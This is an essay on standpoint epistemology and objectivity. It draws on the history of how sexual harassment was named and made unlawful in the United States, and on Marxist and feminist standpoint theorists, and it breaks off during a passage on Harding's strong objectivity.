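# Standpoint epistemology and whether some objective social facts can be known only from certain positions

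## What standpoint epistemology claims and what objectivity can mean

Standpoint epistemology is a family of theories that say what people can know depends partly on their position in social relations such as class, gender and race. Its defenders hold that people disadvantaged by an unequal arrangement can come to understand it better than those who benefit from it. The idea began in Marxist writing about workers under capitalism. Feminist sociologists and philosophers took it up in the 1970s and 1980s, and later writers extended it to race, disability and other kinds of disadvantage.

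Some defenders make a stronger claim about social facts, which are facts that hold because of people's practices, roles and relations, such as who employs whom. They say that some of these facts are fully objective but that only people with certain experiences or values can recognise them. Many philosophers find this close to contradictory, because they think objectivity means leaving out one's own experiences and values.

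### One supervisor, two observers

In her 1979 book on the sexual harassment of working women, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon describes a male supervisor who regularly tells a female subordinate that he wants sexual contact with her. He touches her behind, comments on her clothes and implies that she is "loose". Alice Crary retells the case in *The Methodological Is Political* (2018) to argue that feminist criticism cannot be ethically neutral.

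Suppose two people have watched all this for months and agree on every detail of who said what and who touched whom. One thinks the supervisor is harassing the woman, while the other thinks he is flirting, perhaps clumsily, and doing no harm. What does the second observer lack?

A sceptic will say that the second observer is missing nothing, because the two share all the facts and the first has merely added her disapproval. But if he is missing something, it may be information. MacKinnon stressed, on Crary's telling, that people were less likely to believe a woman who complained, and that women generally had less money to fall back on if they lost their jobs for complaining. Without knowing this, he would not see that the employee cannot safely object to the supervisor's remark. Or he may lack the concept of sexual harassment, although that can't be the whole story. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint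 Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, points out that a person can have the concept and still see "merely harmless flirtation" because he lacks skill in applying it. Or he may have both the information and the concept, but the woman's vulnerability may not strike him as mattering much, so that nothing the supervisor does looks to him like a threat.

The law-review note *Employer Liability for Coworker Sexual Harassment* gives MacKinnon's broad definition of sexual harassment as "the unwanted imposition of sexual requirements" within a relationship of unequal power. A complete list of movements and words does not settle whether the woman wants the attention or how much power the man has over her, so the observers can agree on the whole list and still disagree about either.

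### The three theses

Standpoint theorists usually make three claims. The most modest, the situated knowledge thesis, is that social location shapes and limits what a person can know. Social location means someone's place in relations of class, gender, race and so on, which they hold without any effort. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, gives the example of people who work overnight. They have different employers and live in different cities, but they all sleep during the day and are awake at night, when almost nothing is open, and they learn things about their cities that day workers have little occasion to notice.

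Toole (2019), in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, states the thesis more exactly as the claim that whether a person is in a position to know certain propositions depends partly on nonepistemic social facts about her. "Nonepistemic" distinguishes these facts from things like evidence and reliability, which philosophers have traditionally taken to make a belief more likely to be true. The thesis is limited to certain propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that feminist epistemologists do not claim that gender affects anyone's knowledge that 2+2=4 or that grass is green.

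The epistemic advantage thesis is more ambitious. It is the claim that marginalised people are better placed to know certain things, above all how their own marginalisation works. Toole's 2023 article has the example of a contractor who has to redesign a city block so that people with physical disabilities can use it. The contractor is the official expert, but someone who lives with such a disability probably has a better idea of what needs changing. "Better placed" means more likely to be right, either because the person has more of the relevant evidence or because she handles it more competently. Put like that, the notion is quite ordinary, and nobody objects when we say that car mechanics have an advantage over car owners. The controversy is about whether disadvantage can be a source of it. (Writers also call this the inversion thesis or the epistemic privilege thesis, though Toole and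 Milanovich reserve "privilege" for what a standpoint adds to a mere location.)

According to the achievement thesis, people have to reach a standpoint through collective reflection or political struggle. A standpoint here is a critical understanding of a social arrangement that people work out from the experience of a social location. The usual method is consciousness-raising: people meet in groups, compare their experiences, look for what these have in common and ask what produces the pattern. In her 2019 article, Toole gives an example from her own life that shows why experience alone is not enough. When she was in her last year of high school, a recruiter from a historically black college came to offer her a scholarship. On meeting her, he handed her a packet and left without going through the offer. She found this unnerving and hurtful but could not say what had happened. Years later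 she learned the word "colorism", for the different treatment of people of the same race according to their skin colour, and concluded that the recruiter had been put off by how light-skinned she was. The concept that helped her make sense of the experience came from other people's work.

Standpoint theorists do not hold that belonging to a group automatically brings knowledge. Milanovich writes that epistemic privilege is "never automatic", and Hundleby, in *Thinking Outside-In*, cites Donna Haraway's 1988 remark that seeing from below is "neither easily learned nor unproblematic". Liam Kofi Bright proposed in 2024 to drop the achievement thesis, but even he identified a group's standpoint with what a majority of its members would vote for, and any single member can be in the minority. The woman in MacKinnon's case could herself fail to see what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of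 Philosophy distinguishes knowing in general terms what sexual harassment is from recognising that "I have been sexually harassed".

### What "only from a position" can mean

Standpoint theorists agree that the knowledge is not automatic, but Toole finds that they disagree about who can get it. Sharon Crasnow describes marginalisation as necessary but not sufficient for epistemic privilege, while Maureen Linker says it is neither. They disagree partly because the phrase "knowable only from a certain position" covers at least three claims.

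On the identity reading, only people with a certain social identity can know certain facts. For example, only women could know that a supervisor is harassing his employee. Men could never know it, and they would have no way to check what women reported. This reading also fits badly with the fact that some women don't see harassment in such cases. Toole rejects it for standpoints, but she thinks that only marginalised people can have the advantages that come directly from their location. That seems right, because a man cannot acquire a past in which people treated him as a woman, though he may not need one to know what the supervisor is doing.

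The standpoint reading limits the knowledge to people who have achieved a standpoint, whoever they are. Toole compares this with medical training. A doctor and a patient read the same file, which records anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face. The patient thinks of panic attacks, while the doctor infers high blood pressure. The patient can read the whole file but lacks training, which he could in principle get. On Toole's account, consciousness-raising works similarly and is open to people in dominant positions. Hundleby likewise holds that anyone, not only women, may take part in a feminist standpoint.

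On the evaluative reading, the knowledge requires certain evaluative sensitivities, meaning a readiness to notice particular harms and to feel their importance. Crary takes this view of harassment, writing that such practices "only show up as the abuses they are" to someone with a sense of what social vulnerability means for women. Her view fits the idea that "harassment" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does.

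If the evaluative reading is correct, an observer who has no values, or who has set them all aside, will miss the harassment even if he has memorised the wage statistics and can recite every remark. Men can still recognise it. A man who has never been near a consciousness-raising group, but who sees at once that this woman can neither protest nor easily leave, and is troubled by it, has the sensitivity that the evaluative reading requires, though he does not meet the requirements of the standpoint reading. A woman can lack that sensitivity, for example if she thinks that offices are like that and the employee should toughen up. Experience may well help more women than men acquire the sensitivity, but it is not a condition of having it. Critics who accuse standpoint theory of tying knowledge essentially to identity are therefore attacking the identity reading, and their objection does not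 apply to Crary.

### Facts, judgments and methods

The word "objective" is just as slippery. People apply it to facts, to judgments and to methods, and it means something different each time.

A fact is objective if it holds whether or not anyone believes it or wants it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a room that may feel hot to one person and cold to another, though its temperature does not depend on how either of them feels. Janack (2002) describes this as the appeal to the world as it is, independently of our desires about it. Social facts can be objective in this sense too. Employment would not exist without human practices of hiring and paying, yet a manager who has forgotten that he hired a clerk still employs her. Similarly, a supervisor who is harassing a woman is still harassing her even if he thinks he is being charming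 and the rest of the office agrees with him.

Judgments are objective when they are responsive to the facts and open to correction. Suppose the first observer learns that she misread the situation: the man has no authority over the woman, the two are a couple, and the remarks are a running joke they both enjoy. If she would still call it harassment no matter what she learned, her judgment was never objective, even if it happened to be true.

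Most people probably think a method is objective when it is neutral and impersonal. In *Objectivity*, an essay for a general magazine, Toole expects people who are asked what it means to be objective to mention being unbiased, setting aside their own perspective and keeping their values out of their judgments.

If a supervisor is harassing his employee, that is a fact whatever anyone thinks. It does not follow that an observer who sets all her values aside can find it out, because what makes a fact hold is different from what a person needs in order to detect it. People had high blood pressure before anyone was trained to diagnose it, and the condition does not become a matter of opinion because untrained people overlook it. If values can also be part of what someone needs in order to notice a fact, that fact could be objective even though no neutral method would ever reveal it.

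That is a point about logic, and it does not show that harassment is such a fact. The sceptic can accept it and reply that nothing is left to detect once we take away the observer's values. He can add that values, more than medical training, raise the worry that people see what they hope or fear to see. To meet this worry, one has to show that people with the relevant sensitivity can discover that they were wrong, which is a question about the objectivity of their judgments and not only about whether the fact is independent of opinion.

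### The aperspectival ideal

The objectivity of facts implies that methods should be neutral only if we also assume that we see the world more accurately the more we set aside everything particular to ourselves. This assumption is called the aperspectival ideal. Its best-known statements are by Thomas Nagel, who later named it "the view from nowhere", and Bernard Williams.

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, describes objectivity as a way of understanding. We step back from our present view of something and form a new conception that includes that view, and its relation to the world, among the things to explain. The old view then counts as an appearance, which we can confirm or correct from the new one, and we can repeat the process. Nagel distinguishes three steps in applying this to the physical world. First, we realise that our perceptions come from the action of things on our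 bodies. Next, we realise that the properties responsible also affect other objects and can exist without causing any perceptions, so their true nature need not resemble how they look or feel to us. Finally, we try to form a conception of that nature that does not depend on how it appears to any kind of perceiver. This conception leaves out colours, smells and tastes, and keeps a structure that a rational creature with quite different senses could also understand.

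Williams called the goal the "absolute conception" of the world. According to an article in New Humanist, his argument for it starts with two people, A and B, who both claim to know the world but represent it differently. If both are to have knowledge of one reality, we need a conception of the world that includes A, B and their representations, and that explains how each representation is a perspective on that reality. Williams thought that without such a conception we could not claim to know what is there "anyway".

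This rests on an argument from spatial viewpoints, which Crary (2019) sets out in *Objectivity* in order to criticise it. A round plate looks oval from the side, so to learn its real shape we have to allow for where we are standing. Our senses and feelings also make things appear to us in ways that depend on us. So, the argument goes, we should allow for them too, until we have discounted everything in our view of the world that comes from our own make-up. In the supervisor's case, the argument favours the second observer. The first observer's history as a woman at work, her sense of the danger and her anger are all part of her viewpoint, and if she subtracts them she is left with the list of words and movements on which the two agreed from the start.

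Crary thinks the analogy gives this conclusion very weak support because the step from places to sensibilities is weak. We correct for a spatial viewpoint by relating it to other viewpoints according to known laws, and we keep looking while we do so. We have no such network of viewpoints and laws for correcting our whole capacity to perceive and feel, so the advice to correct for one's position turns into advice to have no position. We can still correct for our position without trying to have none. The first observer, for example, could ask how the scene looks to the employee, to the supervisor and to a newcomer in the office, and revise her opinion accordingly, without giving up her sense that it matters whether a woman can refuse.

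The strict version of the ideal also excludes too much. Putnam's *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* objects that if it is a fact that John, from some perspective, referred to a certain object, then the absolute conception has to include that whole fact, although Williams meant to describe the world in the terms of fundamental physics. That the supervisor hinted the woman is "loose" is also a fact about meaning. The two observers agree that he did, so they already accept facts beyond physics. To use the ideal against the first observer, someone would need a milder version that includes meanings and intentions but excludes values. The argument from spatial viewpoints gives no reason to draw the line there.

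Nagel himself set limits to the ideal. He wrote that not everything is "better understood the more objectively it is viewed", and that pushing detachment too far gives a false picture of things that are essentially points of view. He thought that to understand other minds objectively, we have to see ourselves as one perspective among many while still treating each one as a perspective, which takes sympathetic imagination. In the same lectures, he also defended the objectivity of ethics. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of Nagel's 1986 book, Williams found Nagel's use of "objective" unclear. Nagel says that reality is more than objective reality, yet for him the word describes a style of understanding and not a way in which some things exist. If that is how he uses the word, then things that can't be understood in the detached style may be just as real as things that can.

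Crary prefers to widen the notion of objectivity itself. She distinguishes two kinds of quality that we can describe only by mentioning people's responses. The first kind depends on an actual response, as when my stumble is amusing merely because a child who saw it laughed, and we need not count that as part of how the world is. The second kind is a tendency to produce a response. A green thing, for example, would look green to suitably equipped viewers in suitable conditions, and it is still green in the dark or when nobody is looking. On what Crary calls the wider conception, some qualities of the second kind are wholly objective, in the sense that anyone who fails to register them is missing something. If harassment is one of them, the second observer is like a person who cannot tell red from green, and his calm is not evidence that he sees the office more accurately.

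## How sexual harassment was named and became unlawful, 1974 to 1986

Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, worked as an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, writes that Wood resigned after the stress of fending off the professor's sexual advances made her physically ill. She had first tried and failed to get a transfer, according to The Nation's *Sexual Harassment Law Was Shaped by the Battles of Black Women*. She then applied for unemployment benefits, which New York State refused.

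According to the press release *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), the state ruled that harassment and its physical effects were not good cause for leaving a job, and called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". The refusal did not depend on disbelieving her. The officials were much like the observer who hears every detail of what a supervisor did and sees no harassment.

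### What people knew before the name

Wood took her case to Cornell's Human Affairs Program, where Lin Farley had taught a course on women and work in the autumn of 1974. Little had been written on the subject, so Farley asked the women in the class to talk about their jobs. Every one of the women had quit or lost a job at least once because of how men behaved towards her. Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné recalled that the same was true of Wood and the women on the staff, and that "none of us had ever told anyone before".

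Each woman knew what had happened to her and that she had not wanted it, but she did not know how many others could say the same, and this affects what it is reasonable to conclude. A woman with only her own case to go on may well decide that the man is unpleasant or that she handled him badly. Those explanations become much less likely once a roomful of women from different workplaces tell similar stories.

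The group still needed a word. Sauvigné later told the writer Susan Brownmiller that they had tried "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but wanted a term that covered both subtle and blatant behaviour. Someone suggested "harassment", and they agreed at once. The press release of 3 April 1975 still used several of these terms. On 4 May, 275 women attended a "speak-out" on sexual harassment, and about twenty testified.

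*Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), a transcript from Working Women United, is good evidence of what the name added. After Kate Harps, a secretary, stopped dating her boss, he began to find fault with her typing, her clothes and her arriving thirty seconds late. When a friend raised this with the director of personnel, the director asked whether the boss was touching Harps. He wasn't, and the director took no further interest. The term "sexual harassment" covered both the fault-finding and groping, on the grounds that both were ways for a man to use his power at work for sexual ends. Harps said she had thought the problem was her own inability to cope, and that she was only now starting to feel "it's not me".

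But people could recognise much about sexual harassment without the name. Connie Korbel had waited tables for a restaurant owner who made passes at her on Friday nights and later held back her pay so that she had to stay late to collect it. The bartenders, who had seen him do this to other women, would say that their cars wouldn't start, to give her an excuse to leave. They had no term for what the owner was doing and had never been in her place, yet they saw that she could not simply refuse him. Korbel had understood the owner too, but she realised only while listening to Farley's opening speech that she could not remember a single job without sexual harassment.

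Having the words did not guarantee recognition either. Denise Rush, a union committeewoman, said that when leaflets for the speak-out reached her factory, the men laughed hysterically and shouted "That's sexual harassment!" whenever anybody did anything. Farley reported that women in the local plants were "coming down on both sides".

The organisers asked the audience to accept the validity of everything the speakers said, and not to comment on it or challenge it. This was a sensible way to get frightened people to talk. One speaker had told nobody for two years that her employer had attacked her, because she was sure no one would believe it. But the request also meant that nobody at the meeting could check whether an account was wrong or one-sided, so someone would have to do that elsewhere.

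### The first surveys

At the end of the afternoon the organisers handed out a questionnaire because, as Susan Meyer told the audience, there were no data at all. Wood had already guessed from the platform that at least eight women in ten had been harassed. That August, Nemy reported the results for 185 respondents in the New York Times, in *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*. More than 70% had experienced some form of harassment. About a third had ignored it or pretended it wasn't happening, and in three-quarters of those cases it continued or got worse. Some respondents belonged to a civil service union in Binghamton and were unfamiliar with the issue. The others were not typical of working women, because they had gone out in the rain to a meeting about sexual harassment and had just spent hours hearing testimony.

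The magazine Redbook printed a questionnaire of its own in January 1976. About 9,000 women sent it back, and 88% of them reported harassment. The survey's size does not fix the problem that the women decided for themselves whether to take part. If a million women saw the form, then roughly 7,900 replied that they had been harassed, 1,100 replied that they had not, and 991,000 did not reply. Those replies are consistent with a true share among the million of anything from 0.8% to 99.9%. Presumably women who had been harassed were more likely to reply, but nobody knows how much more likely. The replies cannot show how common harassment was, but thousands of separate reports make it very hard to maintain that it was the quirk of a few odd men.

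That requires choosing respondents at random and getting most of them to answer. Congress asked the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board for such a survey, which the Board published as *Sexual Harassment in the Federal Workplace* (1981). The Board sent questionnaires to over 23,000 federal employees in May 1980 and got 85% of them back. Among those who replied, 42% of the women and 15% of the men reported harassment in the previous two years. If women replied at the same rate as everyone else, the share of all the surveyed women who had been harassed would be between about 36%, if none of those who didn't reply had been, and about 51%, if all of them had.

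The 42% covers conduct ranging from suggestive looks and teasing to attempted rape, so how much of it counts as harassment is debatable. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the activist Phyllis Schlafly's claim, quoted in Time's *New view of sexual harassment*, that harassment was "not a problem for virtuous women, except in the rarest of cases". The Board also found that, five years after the phrase "sexual harassment" first appeared in newspapers, men and women in federal jobs generally agreed that uninvited sexual behaviour was harassment.

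### From a personal urge to a condition of work

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate in employment because of race or sex, among other things. To win under it, a woman had to show that her boss had behaved badly because of her sex and that his behavior had to do with her employment. Baker counts six written opinions by federal trial courts on such claims between 1974 and 1976, and the women lost in five.

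Corne v. Bausch and Lomb, decided in Arizona in March 1975, shows how the judges reasoned. Two clerical workers said they had resigned because of their supervisor's repeated verbal and physical advances. The judge wrote that the supervisor's conduct appeared to be "nothing more than a personal proclivity, peculiarity or mannerism" and that the supervisor was "satisfying a personal urge". In the judge's view, the company had no policy of harassing women and got nothing out of it. He also worried that if he allowed the suit, any advance by one employee to another could end up in federal court, and that employers could protect themselves only by hiring asexual people. In Tomkins v. Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey judge compared the supervisor's alleged conduct to an attack that happened to take place in a corporate corridor instead of a back alley.

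The supervisor probably was satisfying a personal urge, so this reasoning isn't obviously stupid. But that didn't settle the matter, because a man can use the powers of his job to act on a personal motive.

Williams v. Saxbe, decided in April 1976, was the first win. Diane Williams, who worked for the Justice Department, said that her supervisor had turned against her and had her dismissed because she refused his sexual advances. The government argued that the issue was her unwillingness to have sex with him, not her gender, because a man could be unwilling too. Judge Charles Richey rejected this argument because the supervisor had put an obstacle in front of the women in the office and not the men. He considered it irrelevant that the obstacle did not depend on a trait only women have. Newspaper columnists derided the decision, and an appeals court later vacated part of it.

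Paulette Barnes's case is the closest legal parallel to the two observers. Barnes said that she had lost her job at the Environmental Protection Agency because she refused an affair with her superior. In 1974 the trial judge saw an "inharmonious personal relationship" and dismissed her claim. In 1977, in Barnes v. Costle, the appeals court found that the same allegations amounted to sex discrimination. The court reasoned that her superior had picked her out because she was a woman, and had asked her to give in "as the price for holding her job". The trial judge's description had left out this link between the request and the job.

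### MacKinnon's argument

Catharine MacKinnon had worked on the subject as a law student at Yale. Baker notes from a later interview that a clerk on the Barnes case had a copy of her paper. MacKinnon's father was one of the judges in the case. In her 1979 book, *Sexual Harassment of Working Women*, she explains why the link between the request and the job is so common that it need not be stated.

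She starts from the labour market, where most employed women worked in jobs done mainly by women, paid less than men's jobs, and supervised by men. A woman in such a job usually needs a man's approval to keep it and to get promoted, and she has less to fall back on, so he can easily do her serious harm if she refuses him. Complaining is also hard, because the people who would hear her complaint are mostly men of her superior's rank or above. In many of these jobs, employers also expect women to be attractive and pleasant, so his attentions look normal and her objection looks like a bad attitude.

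MacKinnon therefore argued that sexual attention from a superior carries a threat even when he does not state one. "Economic power is to sexual harassment as physical force is to rape," she wrote. A woman's silence, or even her compliance, is then poor evidence that she welcomed the attention. Harassment depends on women's inferior position at work and helps keep them in it, because they quit, lose seniority and start again at the bottom. In law, she argued, it is therefore discrimination against women as a group, and not only a wrong to one woman who would not have been treated that way had she been a man.

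Others had already said much of this. At the speak-out, Farley had said that whether a woman "cooperates" depends on whether she has a husband and how many children she is supporting. Lynn Wehrli of the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a group founded near Boston in 1976, had attributed harassment in her master's thesis to men's power over women and employers' power over workers. Lindsey (1977), in *Sexual Harassment on the Job and How to Stop It*, had argued that waitresses, clerical workers and factory workers suffered most because they were economically vulnerable. MacKinnon turned these observations into a general explanation and then into a theory of discrimination that lawyers could use.

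The federal survey supports part of the argument. Victims harassed by a supervisor were more likely than other victims to expect penalties for refusing. But most victims neither expected nor suffered bad consequences, though a sizeable minority did, particularly women. So the claim that every such advance feels like a threat to the person who receives it is too strong. Federal employees may have been harder to fire than waitresses, in which case the survey would understate the problem elsewhere.

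The argument also fits supervisors better than co-workers. Baker describes women entering construction and mining in these years whose harassment differed from a boss's proposition. Frieda Myers, a Kentucky miner, won a $2,000 settlement from Peabody Coal in 1977 after male co-workers stripped and greased her. The men wanted women out of the mine, and nobody had offered her a promotion in exchange for sex.

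### The guidelines of 1980 and Meritor v. Vinson

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, covered both situations in guidelines that Baker dates to 10 November 1980. The guidelines, as reprinted in *Preventing Sexual Harassment* (1992), applied to "unwelcome sexual advances, requests for sexual favors" and other sexual conduct. Such conduct was harassment if an employee had to submit to it, explicitly or implicitly, as a condition of employment, or if submitting or refusing affected decisions about her. It was also harassment if it interfered unreasonably with her work or created an intimidating, hostile or offensive working environment. Under that last clause, a woman's working environment could be enough to establish harassment, even if she lost no pay or promotion. A federal appeals court accepted the same point in Sandra Bundy's case in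 1981.

In 1986 the question reached the Supreme Court in Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson. Mechelle Vinson, a bank employee in Washington, said that her branch manager had pressed her into sex forty or fifty times over several years, and that she had gone along because she was afraid of losing her job. He denied all of it. The trial court had found that if there was a relationship, it was voluntary. The Supreme Court held that the relevant fact was whether the advances were unwelcome, not whether she had submitted voluntarily. Someone may submit voluntarily, in the sense that nobody physically forces her, to advances she does not welcome.

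The Court also accepted claims about a hostile environment if the harassment was severe or pervasive enough to alter the conditions of employment. Baker considers this test more favourable to plaintiffs than an earlier standard, which had required a serious effect on employees' psychological well-being. The new test shifted attention from the woman's state of mind to her working conditions. But the Court also held that a woman's provocative speech or dress was relevant evidence of whether she had welcomed the advances. It did not say whose perspective judges should use to decide what is severe, and later courts argued over whether it should be that of a "reasonable woman".

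### The women the usual account leaves out

Philosophers mostly know this history through Wood because Miranda Fricker made her a central example in a 2007 book. Nora Berenstain objected in *White Feminist Gaslighting* (2020) that this account leaves out women of colour, who had resisted sexual harassment and sexual violence long before 1975 and brought leading harassment cases. For example, Harriet Jacobs, who had escaped from slavery, described in 1861 how her master had pursued her from the age of fifteen.

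The court record supports Berenstain. Baker identifies three of the six plaintiffs in the early opinions, Barnes, Williams and Margaret Miller, as African American. Bundy and Vinson were also African American. Barnes and Miller first filed their complaints as both race and sex discrimination. Baker argues that their experience of racism and familiarity with the law on it helped them see sexual demands at work as discrimination. Lawyers could also draw on racial harassment cases. In a 1971 case, a Hispanic employee complained that her employer segregated its patients by ethnic origin, and the appeals court agreed that a working environment could itself be discriminatory.

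Six cases are too few to prove that these women understood harassment sooner because they were Black. But the dates alone weaken the simple account that nobody could understand harassment until the group in Ithaca found a word for it. When the court ruled against Barnes in August 1974, Farley had not yet taught her class. Barnes already thought that what had happened to her was discrimination, a concept she had adapted from another kind of case, but the judge would not apply it.

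### Discovery or invention

Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, says that those affected drew on their experience to work out concepts that put them in a position "to delineate an empirical phenomenon". This suggests that these women discovered an existing wrong by creating a new category for it, which seems right for much of the history. As MacKinnon put it, "The unnamed should not be mistaken for the nonexistent." Korbel's employer was holding back her wages to keep her there late whether or not anyone had a term for it, and women were leaving their jobs because of such men before anyone counted how many did.

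Even the courts spoke as if they were discovering something. Congress had not changed the relevant words of Title VII since 1964, so when the appeals court ruled for Barnes, it was saying that the statute had already forbidden what happened to her, though most judges who had considered the question thought otherwise.

The boundaries of the category look much more like a choice, because people who agree on all the facts can still draw them differently, depending on what they want the category for. At the speak-out, Susan Madar described being passed over for jobs because men did not find her attractive, and called this the other side of sexual harassment. The EEOC's definition, which lists advances, requests and sexual conduct, does not obviously cover her case. Farley's 1978 definition, quoted in Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment*, refers to "unsolicited non-reciprocal male behaviour"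 towards women. That would exclude most of the 15% of men who reported harassment in the federal survey, since they usually named a woman as the harasser. Wisconsin's 1978 statute covered only the most severe cases, while Michigan's 1980 statute was broad.

A category whose boundaries people chose can still have clear cases, and the conduct of Korbel's employer is one on any of these definitions. It remains open whether the wrongness of his conduct was a further fact, which the women at the speak-out noticed and the judge in Corne missed, or a judgment that more and more people came to share once they knew about the wages, the firings and the numbers. The speeches, lawsuits and rulings could have been exactly the same in either case.

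## Standpoint theory stated, attacked and restated, 1974 to 2006

While Lin Farley and Catharine MacKinnon were working on sexual harassment, several feminist scholars were independently developing a general theory of why people at the bottom of a social arrangement might understand it better than people at the top. They took their model from Marxism. Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) traces that model through Marx to Hegel, who argued that we can understand the relation between master and slave better if we start from what the slave does.

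### What two hours mean to a worker

The best-known Marxist version is in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lukács), by the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. In the part called *The Standpoint of the Proletariat*, he begins by conceding that social reality is at first sight "the same" for workers and owners, and that they may seem to differ only in how they value it. People say much the same about the two observers of MacKinnon's supervisor. Lukács found some truth in this view, but he thought it confused the facts with what everyone notices first.

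Lukács's main example is working time. If a factory owner lengthens the shift from ten hours to twelve, he records a fifth more of one input, just as he would record a fifth more coal. But the worker has to be there while his labour is used, so he loses two hours in which he would have slept, seen his children or read. Lukács says that what the owner treats as quantities are for the worker "the decisive, qualitative categories of his whole physical, mental and moral existence".

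The owner and the worker can both see the exchange of hours for wages, which looks like any other sale. The exchange hides a relation between people, in which one controls how the other spends most of his waking life. The owner can run his business for decades without thinking of it that way, and it is in his interest not to. He also sees himself as the person who makes things happen. The worker cannot easily keep up that illusion about himself, and he has a strong motive to find out how the arrangement works.

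Lukács also borrows an argument from Marx about machines. Some economists said that machinery in itself shortens and lightens work, and that factory workers had longer and harder days because of how capitalists used it. They concluded that machinery involved no real conflict. Lukács replies that they have separated the machine from the relations in which people use it, and then treated what is left as the real object. The personnel director who asked only whether Kate Harps's boss was touching her made a similar mistake. A boss's complaint about his secretary's typing seems to be only about typing until we learn that she has stopped dating him. These relations are facts too. This is a good answer to an observer who has overlooked the relations, but not to one who knows all about them and still thinks that nothing is wrong.

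Lukács claimed much more than this. He held that when workers understand themselves, they also understand the objective nature of society as a whole, and that an adequate analysis of capitalism "must remain beyond the grasp of bourgeois thinkers". But someone can know what a twelve-hour shift is like without knowing how a banking crisis starts. Harding also points out that Marx, Engels and Lukács did not do the kind of labour from which they reasoned. If they were right about capitalism, people can get this knowledge without being workers. Lukács also did not think that workers get it automatically. They live under the same conditions that make labour look like a thing with a price, and their situation forces them to look further but does not guarantee what they will find.

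### Four feminist versions

The Canadian sociologist Dorothy Smith published an early feminist version of standpoint theory in 1974. She asked why sociologists had so little to say about what most women did all day. According to *Feminist Standpoint Theory* (2006), a set of University of Regina lecture notes on Smith, her complaint was that sociologists looked only at "the male, public social world".

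Smith's explanation, on Harding's account, is that the better women do their work, the less men notice it as work. Women look after people's bodies and homes by cooking, cleaning, nursing the sick and raising children. This frees men in offices and universities to spend their days with concepts. A professor whose dinner is always ready has no occasion to ask how it got there, and he may then write about society as though caring for people were a natural process rather than work. A woman who has to move every day between conceptual work and caring for people is more likely to notice that the concepts leave out that care.

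Smith thought that women had this problem too. In the same paper, she describes seeing an Indian family from a train in Ontario, standing above a river and watching the train go by. She could report the scene accurately, but her report depended on her position in the train, and she did not know what the family would have said about it. According to Campbell's *Dorothy Smith and Knowing the World We Live In*, Smith later developed a research method called institutional ethnography, which she described as "a sociology for people".

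The American political theorist Nancy Hartsock stayed closer to Marx. Her 1983 essay *The Feminist Standpoint*, reprinted in 2020, starts from the sexual division of labour, especially women's work as mothers and in helping to provide the food, clothing and other things a household needs to live. A male factory worker also produces things, but he can go home at the end of his shift, often to a meal a woman has made. Her work includes producing and raising people, which the language of wages and prices describes very badly. Hartsock thought this work gave feminists the material for a better account of society, as factory work had given Marx the material for his, but she cautioned that it would only begin to construct a standpoint.

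Hartsock also used object relations theory to explain how the division of labour shapes people's minds. This branch of psychoanalysis holds that infants form their personalities through their relations with their caregivers. The argument is that because the caregiver is usually a woman, boys learn to define themselves by separating from her, while girls define themselves more by their connection with her. This was the weakest part of Hartsock's account and drew most of the later criticism.

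In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins started from a different kind of work, paid domestic service. She notes that in 1940 almost 60% of employed African American women were domestic workers. They cooked and cleaned for white families, brought up their children and heard their secrets, but never became part of the family. Collins calls them outsiders within. They could see that their employers owed their position to the advantages of racism, not to special talent. The sociologist Judith Rollins worked as a domestic for six months as part of her research. Once, while she was having lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she weren't there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing.

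Collins thinks that Black women in sociology are in a similar position. They learn the same theories as other students, but they also know a good deal about the people those theories misdescribe. For example, a student might read that Black women are poor because they lack motivation, when she knows that her mother and grandmother faced discrimination at work. What other sociologists treat as normal will look to her like an anomaly. Her advantage is that she can compare the theory with what she knows. The mismatch gives her, but not her classmates, a reason to check the textbook. It doesn't prove the textbook wrong, since her family may be unusual. Collins adds that Black women may not see their own standpoint clearly, and that one job of Black intellectuals is to clarify it.

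In a 1988 article, Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, attacked the "God-trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. All seeing is done from some place, with some eyes or instruments, and it always misses something. Haraway argued that a partial view can be more objective than a supposedly total one because we can hold somebody accountable for it. "The thermometer by the door read 12 degrees at nine o'clock" is much easier to check than "It was freezing in there", because the speaker has said where she took the reading and what she used. This accountability interested Haraway more than the question of which group sees best. She rejected relativism for the same reason as the God-trick, since someone who says that all views are equally good does not take responsibility for any of them. She also warned against assuming that the view from below is innocent.

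### Strong objectivity

Sandra Harding, an American philosopher, tried to turn these ideas into a research procedure she called strong objectivity. She claimed that politically engaged knowledge from the margins could increase objectivity, which the scientific establishment found paradoxical, according to *In Memoriam*, an obituary in the journal *Signs* published after her death in 2025.

Her case against ordinary neutrality depends on the claim that repeating experiments helps scientists remove the values and interests on which they differ, but not those they all share. If several teams repeat an experiment and only one has a stake in the outcome, its results will stand out from the rest. Suppose that each observer's report is the truth *t*, plus an error *s* that all of them share, plus a personal error *e*. As more observers report, their personal errors tend to cancel out, and the average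 approaches *t* + *s*. Adding more observers of the same kind therefore makes everyone more confident in an answer that is still wrong by *s*.

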